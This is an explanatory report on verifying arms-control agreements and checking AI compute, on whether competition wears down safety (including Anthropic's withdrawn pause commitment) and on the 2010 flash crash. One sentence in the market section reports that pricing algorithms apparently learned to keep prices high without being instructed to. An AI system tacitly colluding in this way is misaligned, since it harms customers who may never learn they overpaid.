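Nearly every technology has both civilian and military uses, but some are much harder to limit than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) traces the difference to two properties. The first is how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. The second is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. An inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about the rest of a country's forces, whereas an inspector at a drone factory may learn how the country makes many other things.

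Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 weapons technologies on both properties. Some changed over time and so count twice, which gives 29 cases. The table shows examples of each combination.

| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: treaties with various kinds of checking | Warships, aircraft, tanks: treaties that rely on spying or restricted inspections |
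| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: treaties with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970: failure to agree |

They call the bottom right-hand corner a "dead zone". It holds five cases, and only biological weapons produced a treaty.

Between 1978 and 1989 the superpowers tried three times to ban anti-satellite weapons and failed. The Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle, because a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Americans insisted they would never use the shuttle this way, but they struggled to find a way to prove it. Inspections might have helped, but by then American forces relied so heavily on satellites that the Reagan administration considered what inspections would disclose an unacceptable risk.

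Vaynman worked on both studies, but they differ on why the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 and then limited the same kind of missile in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe credit a change in the rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and tested missiles with the same boosters from the same sites. By 1970 it was putting its missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. The difference matters for AI because engineers can set out to invent better monitoring equipment, but it would be harder to get developers to build military AI that looks different from civilian AI, since they save money by using the same models for both.

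Five cases are little evidence for a dead zone, and the ratings come from Vaynman and Volpe, who proposed the theory. They also accept that whether states agree depends on the balance of power and domestic politics as well as technology.

### Four attempts and why they turned out as they did

In 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to limit their largest warships. The treaty allowed Britain and the United States equal tonnage, and Japan three-fifths as much. It provided for no inspectors, but a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of a new one "from one source or another". Spies might miss a slightly overweight ship, but that hardly mattered. According to Coe and Vaynman, this treaty and its successor, signed in London in 1930, held back competition in large warships until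 the mid-1930s, when Japan abandoned the limits.

The same powers also discussed limits on armies and air forces, but did not agree on any. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Inspectors could have checked such limits, as the Allies had shown by supervising defeated Germany. But Britain did not want inspectors at home, because its stocks of war material had run down and the Admiralty's plans depended on keeping that secret. Britain had also promised to defend France against German attack, and France would have trusted that promise less if it had seen how low the stocks were. The United States worried about what Japanese inspectors would learn about its defences in the Philippines.

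The ease of checking helps explain why rivals limited battleships but not bombers, though it doesn't explain why they wanted a treaty at all. All these governments were short of money after the First World War, and the Washington conference also settled several political quarrels in the Pacific. American codebreakers helped by reading Japan's telegrams and learning the lowest ratio it would accept. The limits did not last once Japan's aims changed, even though they were easy to check.

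In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous nuclear work everywhere, from uranium mines to processing plants. American advisers had concluded that inspection alone would not be enough, because the same plants can serve power stations and bombs. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan, added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only when the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned before the controls were set up. In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan then stalled in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb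 in 1949.

Historians still disagree about why the Baruch Plan failed. Some blame Baruch's terms, which would have let the Americans keep their bombs while everyone else submitted to controls. Others doubt that any terms would have satisfied Stalin, who in August 1945 had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb. The trade-off between transparency and security could also explain the failure, since the plan would have sent foreign inspectors around a closed country that was hiding how badly the war had weakened it. Any one of these could have been enough to make the plan fail, so its failure is weak evidence for each of them.

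By early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were close to banning all nuclear tests. Instruments abroad could detect explosions in the air, under water and in space, but seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake without on-site inspections. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recounts that Khrushchev offered three inspections a year while the Americans asked for seven. Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator had already said two to four would be enough, but the negotiator denied it. The treaty signed that summer banned tests everywhere except underground. Both countries kept testing underground for decades, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

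The gap of four inspections was not the only obstacle to a complete ban. Daley points out that both sides' numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could tolerate, not expert calculations. The two sides also disagreed over how inspections would work. President Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate, where many members distrusted any figure the Soviet Union would accept, and weapons laboratories in both countries wanted to go on testing. The treaty did end most of the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public, which may have reduced the pressure for a complete ban.

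The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went further on paper than any of these, because it banned an entire class of weapons, but it provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded a secret programme, much of it behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat that also did genuine pharmaceutical work. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence.

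The lack of inspectors made cheating easier but may not have caused it. Some Soviet officials apparently assumed that the United States was cheating too, although President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969. Inspectors might not have helped much, since a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same equipment. In the 1990s governments tried to negotiate an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose trade secrets and defensive research.

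Vaynman and Volpe count this treaty as support for their theory because its verification problems were so severe. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since they would also have counted a failure to sign as support. The case shows that governments can sign a treaty they have no way to check, and that one of them can then break it for nearly twenty years.

### Can anyone check an AI agreement?

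Both of Vaynman and Volpe's properties make it hard for rivals to agree on limits for trained AI models. The same model can help a hospital plan its shifts and an air force plan its strikes, and an outside observer can't tell which it is doing. Companies and armed forces are building such models into much of what they do, so a rival allowed to examine one closely might learn about many other systems. A model is also a file that people can copy, which makes counting models far less useful than counting missiles. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that attempts to control AI will face insurmountable challenges, even if governments come to want controls.

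Governments could limit what people do with AI instead of what they may build. In 2024, for example, the United States and China agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Such a rule requires less knowledge of the other side's technology than a limit on building does, but a government may learn of a violation only after the damage is done.

Vaynman and Volpe's data do not cover chips, because they left out components such as microprocessors. They remarked that most of the technologies they left out would be widely used and have military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart. No treaty had limited those technologies, but they thought this was partly because states had little to gain from limiting them. AI chips seem to belong in the dead zone too, since a chip training a model to design weapons looks exactly like one training a chatbot.

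But an agreement could limit the size of a computation, whatever its purpose. Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use enormous amounts of electricity, and these data centres are much easier to find than a file. In this respect the chips are more like nuclear material than like drones. However, a limit on size would also restrict civilian work. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar option from the years between the world wars. A ban on making all motor vehicles would have been easier to check than a ban on military ones, but the economy would have had to do without cars and lorries.

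Daley considers a less demanding bargain, in which the United States and China would give each other advance notice of any training run above a certain size. Laboratories and data centres would keep records that would show any tampering. A jointly run office would compare these records with lists of who owns which chips, and would ask for access if the figures did not match. Future chips could also use cryptography to prove how much computation they had done without revealing what the computation was.

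This is the best argument that rivals can check AI hardware much as they once checked missiles and warheads. Nuclear inspectors had tools of the same kind. The factory sensor of 1987 could pick out a banned missile while keeping the others secret, and under the later New START treaty, inspectors could count a missile's warheads beneath covers that hid their design. If chips can do something similar, the trade-off between transparency and security is less severe, which makes an agreement more likely in Coe and Vaynman's model.

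Daley is less optimistic than his proposal might suggest. He expects better analysis, some of it done by AI, to make it easier to spot an undeclared training run in a data centre's records. But it would also make it easier to work out from those records what a company or an army was trying to build, so governments would want to hand over less. That would leave more doubt about cheating, which opponents of the agreement at home could use to demand more inspection. The scheme would also need the cooperation of every other country that hosts large numbers of the chips.

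Training methods are also improving, so developers need less computation to reach the same level of ability, and a fixed threshold would miss more and more of the models it was meant to catch. Inspectors also learn little about existing models by counting chips. For now, hardware checks look good enough to support early warning of very large training runs, but much too weak to support a ban on dangerous models, where one hidden copy could be a serious violation. No two rival governments have yet tried using them even for early warning.

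A leader may also have no reason to agree. Daley notes that a country that expects a lasting and decisive advantage from AI gains nothing by warning its rivals, although those behind might welcome a warning. In 1946 the United States did propose nuclear controls while it was ahead, and the Soviet Union refused them, but the controls would have let the United States keep its bombs for some time.

### Where things stood at the end of 2026

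The old agreements were running out just as governments began to talk about new ones. New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections under the treaty had stopped in 2020. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) notes that the expiry left the two countries with no agreed limit on these weapons for the first time in decades. *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, gives Moscow's account, in which Russia offered to keep the main limits for a time but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

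On 19 November the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and made no arms control commitments, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026). China has long resisted formal nuclear talks with the other two countries, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs.

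The widest commitments on AI came from countries that are not leading its development. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that the signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). Independent oversight would require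 outside inspection, which is what governments have most often refused.

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Washington. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. But the White House announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the administration's term for advanced AI, and a channel for each country to tell the other about serious incidents.

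Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that this is not arms control, because it restrains neither side and includes no means of checking or enforcement. She compares it to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and misunderstanding. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to the same article.

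Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on the day of the three-way summit. Analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) expected it to change little on AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports more progress, but a news aggregator is weak evidence for such an important agreement.

So far the two governments have agreed only to things that need no inspectors, as Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict, though Trump's reluctance is a simpler explanation. As Daley writes, verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. The incident channel needs less goodwill than a treaty would, but it involves the same trade-off on a smaller scale, because a government that reports an accident also reveals a weakness to its rival. The channel will be most useful if each side reports accidents that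 the other could not have discovered.

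## Does competition wear down safety and shared resources?

Competition tends to wear down safety and shared resources when the people who cut corners keep the profit and others bear the harm. Penalties such as fines, lawsuits and lost customers can prevent this by making it expensive to cut corners. Some villages have protected shared pastures this way for centuries, and airlines became very safe while competing fiercely on price. For AI developers these penalties are still weak, and in February 2026 a leading company cited competition as a reason for withdrawing a safety promise.

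### A game with a fine

Suppose two firms sell the same kind of product, and each decides whether to maintain safety or cut it. The table shows what one firm earns, depending on what its rival does.

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 3 | 1 |
| **Cuts safety** | 4 | 2 |
| **Cuts safety and pays a fine of 2** | 2 | 0 |

Without the fine, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma again. Each earns 1 more by cutting safety whatever its rival does, so both cut it and earn 2 each instead of 3. The fine makes being careful the better choice by 1, whatever the rival does, so both firms are careful, neither pays the fine, and each earns 3. Firms in this position therefore have a reason to ask for regulation.

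A firm gains 1 by cutting safety, so any fine above 1 is enough if the regulator catches every offender. If the regulator catches one in ten, the fine must be above 10. The fine also has to apply to every firm. If the law covers only one of the firms, that firm is careful and earns 1, while its foreign rival cuts safety and earns 4. The regulated firm earned more when both were cutting safety, so it will probably lobby against the law.

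Repeated dealings can sometimes replace the fine. Suppose each firm is careful until the other cuts safety, then cuts safety itself in every later round. A firm that cuts first gains 1 once and loses 1 in every later round, so it ends up worse off on average if the chance of another round is always above one half. But this works only if the rival notices the cut, and a firm that expects to win the whole market for good has little to lose in later rounds.

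The game leaves out everyone except the two firms. If most of the harm falls on people outside the firms, the firms might earn 3.5 each when both cut safety. They would then prefer that outcome to both staying careful, and no agreement between them would help the people harmed. Someone outside the industry would have to impose the fine.

### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's villages

The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the overgrazed pasture famous in a 1968 essay, *The Tragedy of the Commons*. He argued that freedom to use an open resource ruins everyone, and he proposed private ownership, or laws and taxes that a majority accepts. He gave little thought to users who already had their own rules, and in the 1990s he conceded that he should have written about the "unmanaged" commons.

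The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied shared resources that had lasted. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule barred villagers from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Neighbours could easily check each other's numbers, and the official who fined offenders kept half of each fine. At Alanya in Turkey, about a hundred fishers drew lots each September for named fishing spots and moved one spot along each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. If a fisher took the wrong spot, the person whose turn it was would soon find them there.

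In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom listed eight features that the lasting cases tended to share. The resource and the group allowed to use it were clearly defined, the rules suited local conditions, and users could help to change them. Monitors were users or answered to them. Penalties started small and rose for repeat offenders, and users had a cheap way to settle disputes. The government let users organise, and larger systems consisted of smaller ones with their own rules. Ostrom also described failures, including other Turkish fisheries where the fishers never agreed on limits.

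Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás checked the list against 91 published studies in 2010 and found good support for it. They suggested splitting three of the principles in two, for example by separating clear rules about who may fish from clear boundaries around the fishing ground. The evidence is still mostly correlational. Villagers who trust each other may find it easier both to monitor a pasture and to look after it, so the monitoring itself may not be what protects the pasture.

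Many of these communities were also small. Dasdan (2026) explains in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that if the gain from taking more stays the same while the harm is spread over more people, each person is more tempted to take more. The extra cow that left its owner 0.8 ahead among ten herdsmen would bring no net gain if only two shared the pasture, but would leave its owner 0.98 ahead if a hundred did. Only a few companies build the most capable AI, which should make agreement easier, but their mistakes put billions of people at risk who have no say in the rules.

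### Cod and the ozone layer

People had fished for cod off Newfoundland for about five centuries when large factory trawlers arrived from Europe in the 1950s. The catch of northern cod peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968 and had fallen below 150,000 a decade later. This decline fit Hardin's account of the commons. In 1977 Canada took control of the waters up to 200 miles from its coast, which put most of the stock under one government, but the fishery still collapsed.

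Canada had helped its own fleet expand, and its scientists overestimated the number of fish. They relied partly on trawlers' catch rates, which stay high while a shrinking stock bunches together. The scientists did advise a limit of about 125,000 tonnes for 1989, but the minister allowed 235,000 because of the jobs at stake. Canada closed the fishery in 1992, at first for two years, and about 30,000 people lost their jobs. It reopened a small commercial fishery in 2024, with a limit of 18,000 tonnes. Competition between countries explains the first decline, but the final collapse happened under a regulator that set the limit too high.

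The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. The first 24 countries to sign agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. They soon strengthened this to a complete phase-out, and every member of the United Nations has since joined. Use of the controlled chemicals has fallen by about 99%. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

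Few companies made CFCs, and one of them, DuPont, supplied about a quarter of the world's total. The large producers could develop and sell substitutes, so a ban did not put them out of business. Members of the Montreal Protocol agreed not to trade in CFCs, or in some products containing them, with countries that stayed outside. Rich members paid poorer ones to make the change. Scientists also monitored the atmosphere well enough to detect when some factories in eastern China started making a banned CFC again after 2012. Emissions fell once the cheating became public.

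The economist Scott Barrett showed in 1994 why environmental treaties seldom do so well. No world government can force a country to join, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, which means that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In a simple version of Barrett's model, ten identical countries share an atmosphere. Each unit of pollution that a country cuts is worth 1 to every country, and cutting *q* units costs the country that makes the cut *q*²/2. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit. If *k* countries join a treaty, each cuts *k* units, because each unit cut is worth *k* to the members together.

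| Members | Each member's payoff | Each outsider's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 9.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 9 | 41.5 | 81.5 |
| 10 | 50 | – |

If all ten countries join the treaty, each gets a payoff of 50. But a country that left would get 81.5, because it would benefit from the other nine countries' cuts while making hardly any itself. Countries keep gaining by leaving until only three members remain. A treaty of three raises the average payoff from 9.5 to 14.3, a small part of the gain from full cooperation. Barrett found that in other versions a treaty can attract many members, but mainly when they gain little by cooperating.

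Trade sanctions can change this result. In the example, a country gains 31.5 by leaving the full treaty, so it would stay if leaving cost it more than that in lost trade. Sanctions work best once most countries have joined, because an outsider then has few trading partners left.

The Montreal Protocol also addressed an easier problem. American officials estimated in the late 1980s that controlling CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it roughly $1.4 trillion in benefits even if no other country acted, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. On those figures, the United States was not in a prisoner's dilemma. An AI company that stopped building its most capable models would give up a great deal of money, and it has no safe substitute to sell.

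### How airlines became safe

Gupta (2020), in *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, summarises a study in which Will Hunt interviewed people in the aviation industry about automation. Hunt found little evidence that competition would overwhelm safety, even though thin profit margins and many competitors might push airlines to save money on it. He found a slow race to the top, in which companies were using AI for jobs such as planning routes and predicting when parts would need maintenance, but were not handing it control of the aircraft. He also found early signs that military aviation was even more cautious.

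Aviation companies have reasons to be careful. Regulators must certify new systems, which takes years. A crash brings fines, lost orders and lasting damage to the company's reputation, and frightens passengers away from other airlines too. The industry therefore discourages companies from advertising their safety. When an Airbus advertisement implied that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's, airlines objected so strongly that Airbus withdrew it. Companies also tell each other about their mistakes. Higgins, in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, credits this sharing for much of the improvement in safety, though about 185,000 people have died in civilian aviation accidents since powered flight began.

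The Boeing 737 MAX shows that competition can still do harm under these conditions. Boeing launched it in 2011 to answer a new Airbus model, and wanted pilots to be able to switch to it without expensive simulator training. An automatic system that could push the nose down relied on a single sensor, and most pilots did not know the system existed. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. American regulators grounded the aircraft for twenty months, and the crashes and grounding cost Boeing many billions of dollars. The prospect of such losses did not prevent the crashes, but it gave every manufacturer a reason to avoid repeating them. An industry can learn this way only if it survives its accidents and can trace their causes.

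Races to the top are therefore possible, and *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* cites Hunt's study to make the point that competition works differently in different industries. Whether AI development will resemble aviation depends on what happens to a careless company.

### What makes a careless AI developer pay?

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) wrote in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that customers, liability law and regulation usually make companies invest in safety. They argued that all three appeared weaker for AI than for other industries, and much of that still holds.

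Customers reward safety only if they can see it. They soon notice if a chatbot gives bad answers, but they can't tell how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) tries to help by grading companies on safety, and it failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral objected that the method penalises companies whose customers can download a model and add their own safeguards. Even accurate grades would not be enough if the people at risk were not the buyers. Askell and colleagues make the same point about faulty car brakes, which can also injure pedestrians.

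Liability could make companies pay for harm to strangers, but the victims have to show what went wrong. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that AI companies disclose too little about their testing and safeguards for outsiders to check safety claims or establish who is responsible. A company also can't pay out more than it is worth, so liability is better suited to ordinary accidents than to a catastrophe.

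Regulation has changed most since 2019. California, New York and the European Union now require developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. But this is a modest duty, and California's law caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). If being ahead is worth even a small fraction of that, the fine is far too small to make care the winning strategy in the game above.

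Askell and colleagues also list five factors that help companies cooperate. Four match the payoffs in that game. Cooperation is more likely if both firms gain a lot when both are careful (the 3), if a careful firm loses little when its rival cuts safety (the 1), if a firm gains little by cutting safety alone (the 4), and if both suffer badly when both cut safety (the 2). The fifth factor is trust. Raising the 3 to 5, for example, turns the game into a stag hunt, in which a firm should be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too. Lowering the 2 to 0 instead turns it into chicken, in which a firm that expects its rival to cut safety does better by being careful.

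Fear of a shared disaster gives AI companies a strong reason to want everyone to be careful, but a weaker reason to be careful before others are. In the game of chicken, a driver who swerves is safe, but a careful AI company can still be harmed by a disaster that a careless one causes. The worse that disaster is, the lower the careful company's payoff.

How much a company gains by being first also matters. Askell and colleagues accept that this advantage may be small, since companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. They also think the race may have no end point, which would give companies time to respond to each other's conduct. Both conditions would make a race to the bottom less likely.

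### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required stronger safeguards as models became more capable, and committed the company to pause if it could not provide them in time. Anthropic hoped other companies would follow. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, counts 11 others that have adopted similar frameworks.

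Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause and attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

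Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons for the change that have less to do with competitors. Its tests often could not show whether a model had become dangerous enough to require stronger safeguards. A long laboratory trial on biological risks gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it finished. Governments had acted slowly. Some of the strictest safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for any company to build alone.

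Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the new policy but came to see it more favourably. They point out that Anthropic kept its existing protections and weakened only its promises about future ones. The old promise was also less firm than it looked, because since the policy's second version Anthropic had reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards. And a company that must pause when its model crosses a threshold has a motive to deny that the model has crossed it. But they think dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse.

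*The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety organised and published on 18 November 2026, is much harsher. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the organisers cited the dropped commitment and also accused the company of lobbying to weaken safety bills. More than a thousand people have signed the statement, including critics of AI and people who want it built as fast as possible.

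The statement is right that Anthropic weakened its pledges, but "quietly" seems inaccurate, since Anthropic announced the change publicly and gave its reasons. Williams and Freund more fairly complain that Anthropic had let people believe the old promise was more binding than it was. Whether the charge of hypocrisy holds depends on how rivals would respond if Anthropic held back. Racing may be consistent with its warnings if they would carry on at the same speed, but if they would slow down too, Anthropic is helping to create the race it complains about. Nobody has tried holding back, and Anthropic wrote in the new policy that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

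The case is good evidence that competition can weaken promises about safety, but weaker evidence that it has made AI less safe. Anthropic has an interest in presenting its choice as forced, but people with less to gain describe the same pressure. According to Fortune (2026), Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, saying the two companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety.

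Anthropic replaced the old promise with conditional ones. If it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its closest competitors can make such an argument, it will at least match their safeguards, again delaying if necessary. These promises suit a stag hunt, where each side is willing to be careful if the others are. But the policy does not require Anthropic to delay in the most worrying case, a close race in which one competitor is careless.

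### Can AI companies raise standards together?

The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 is the best example so far of AI companies raising standards together. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within months of Anthropic's, and some companies also built similar filters against requests for help with biological weapons. No company had to fall far behind to do this. Anthropic describes the cost of its safeguards as reasonable. Its new policy also commits it to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards if it can do so at a similar cost.

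Companies have found it harder to keep restraints that cost them business. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models, according to the Future of Life Institute. Competition for contracts may explain this, but the companies may also have changed their minds about whether democracies' armed forces should have AI. Whatever the reason, the reversals show that voluntary bans do little to bind companies.

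In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing belief that a slowdown might be needed but that no company could risk starting one alone. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom.

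The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably, but Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself and notes that Anthropic was ahead at the time. A slowdown that preserved the companies' current positions would benefit the leader, so its terms are worth examining closely, but it would not necessarily be bad for everyone else.

In November Amodei followed up with principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists them as risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with employee-level access, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a way to pace the most advanced development. Such a law could act like the fine in the game, provided it covered every serious competitor, including those abroad.

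State lawmakers from New York, Illinois and California have asked the companies not to wait for one. In a letter published by Senator Scott Wiener's office, they called for a pacing agreement that the companies would negotiate and independent bodies would verify. Verification would give a careful company some assurance that its rivals were being careful too, which the voluntary frameworks mostly do not. But the companies would have to draft the agreement narrowly, because rivals that can agree to delay a product for safety could also do so for profit, which competition law exists partly to prevent.

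## What happened when markets were handed to interacting algorithms?

Automated markets usually work well, but they have failed in two ways. Prices have sometimes collapsed within minutes or even milliseconds as trading programs reacted to one another. Pricing programs also seem to have learned to keep prices high without being instructed to. Markets recovered from the crashes because exchanges could stop trading and cancel the worst trades. High prices are harder to correct because customers may never find out that they overpaid.

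These markets are the closest precedent for AI agents because machines were already trading with each other faster than anyone could follow. However, most of those machines used fixed rules to do one narrow job.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

American share prices had been falling all day on 6 May 2010 amid worry about Greek government debt. The *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, published that September by the CFTC, the American futures regulator, and the SEC, which regulates the stock market, is the official account of what happened next. It centres on the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. An investor who fears a fall can sell E-minis instead of hundreds of separate shares.

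At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how quickly the order would be filled. It finished in about 20 minutes. Earlier that year, the same company had taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, partly by hand.

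High-frequency trading firms bought many of the contracts at first. These firms use fast computers to buy and sell within seconds, and try not to hold much at any moment. Other traders bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the selling to the stock market. By 2:41 the high-frequency firms held about as much as they wanted and began to sell too.

The sale program then made matters worse because it reacted to trading volume rather than demand. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute and the program sells 900 in the next. If fast firms pass the same contracts among themselves until volume reaches 50,000, the program sells 4,500, even though no new investor has arrived to buy them. Something like this happened in the 14 seconds up to 2:45:27, when the fast firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but added only about 200 to their holdings.

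Meanwhile, buyers withdrew, and by 2:45:28 the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. In Senate testimony for CME, which runs the exchange, Duffy (2010) described a final drop of 12.75 points in about half a second, on sales of only 1,100 contracts. The E-mini had by then lost about 5% in under five minutes.

The drop set off an automatic safeguard that stopped trading for five seconds, though traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and then climbed, and by 3:08 it was nearly back to where it had been.

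Individual shares took longer to settle. Many trading programs had switched off when prices moved too far, so some sell orders could be matched only with "stub quotes", token offers that nobody expected to be accepted. The consulting company Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent within three minutes and then returned to $39.51, while Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000 (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016, *The Flash Crash*). Exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*.

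### Who or what caused it?

The official account attributes the crash mainly to a large, clumsy sale when traders were already nervous. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied the part fast traders played. They used records of every E-mini trade by every account to compare 6 May with the three days before it.

The fast firms' holdings moved with prices during the fall much as they had on the earlier days. These firms never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and slower market makers never held more than 1,500, so together they could absorb only a small part of a 75,000-contract sale. However, shortly before the pause the fast firms hurriedly sold about 2,000 contracts, and prices fell further as they did so. Still, they seem to have traded as they usually did, which had caused no such damage earlier in the week. Testing one of their programs alone on an ordinary day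 would probably not have revealed the danger.

In 2015 the American government named another suspect, Navinder Sarao, a trader in London. The following year he admitted to "spoofing", which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders he intended to cancel. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his orders made up 20% to 29% of all offers to sell E-minis on the day of the crash, and his program changed them more than 81,000 times.

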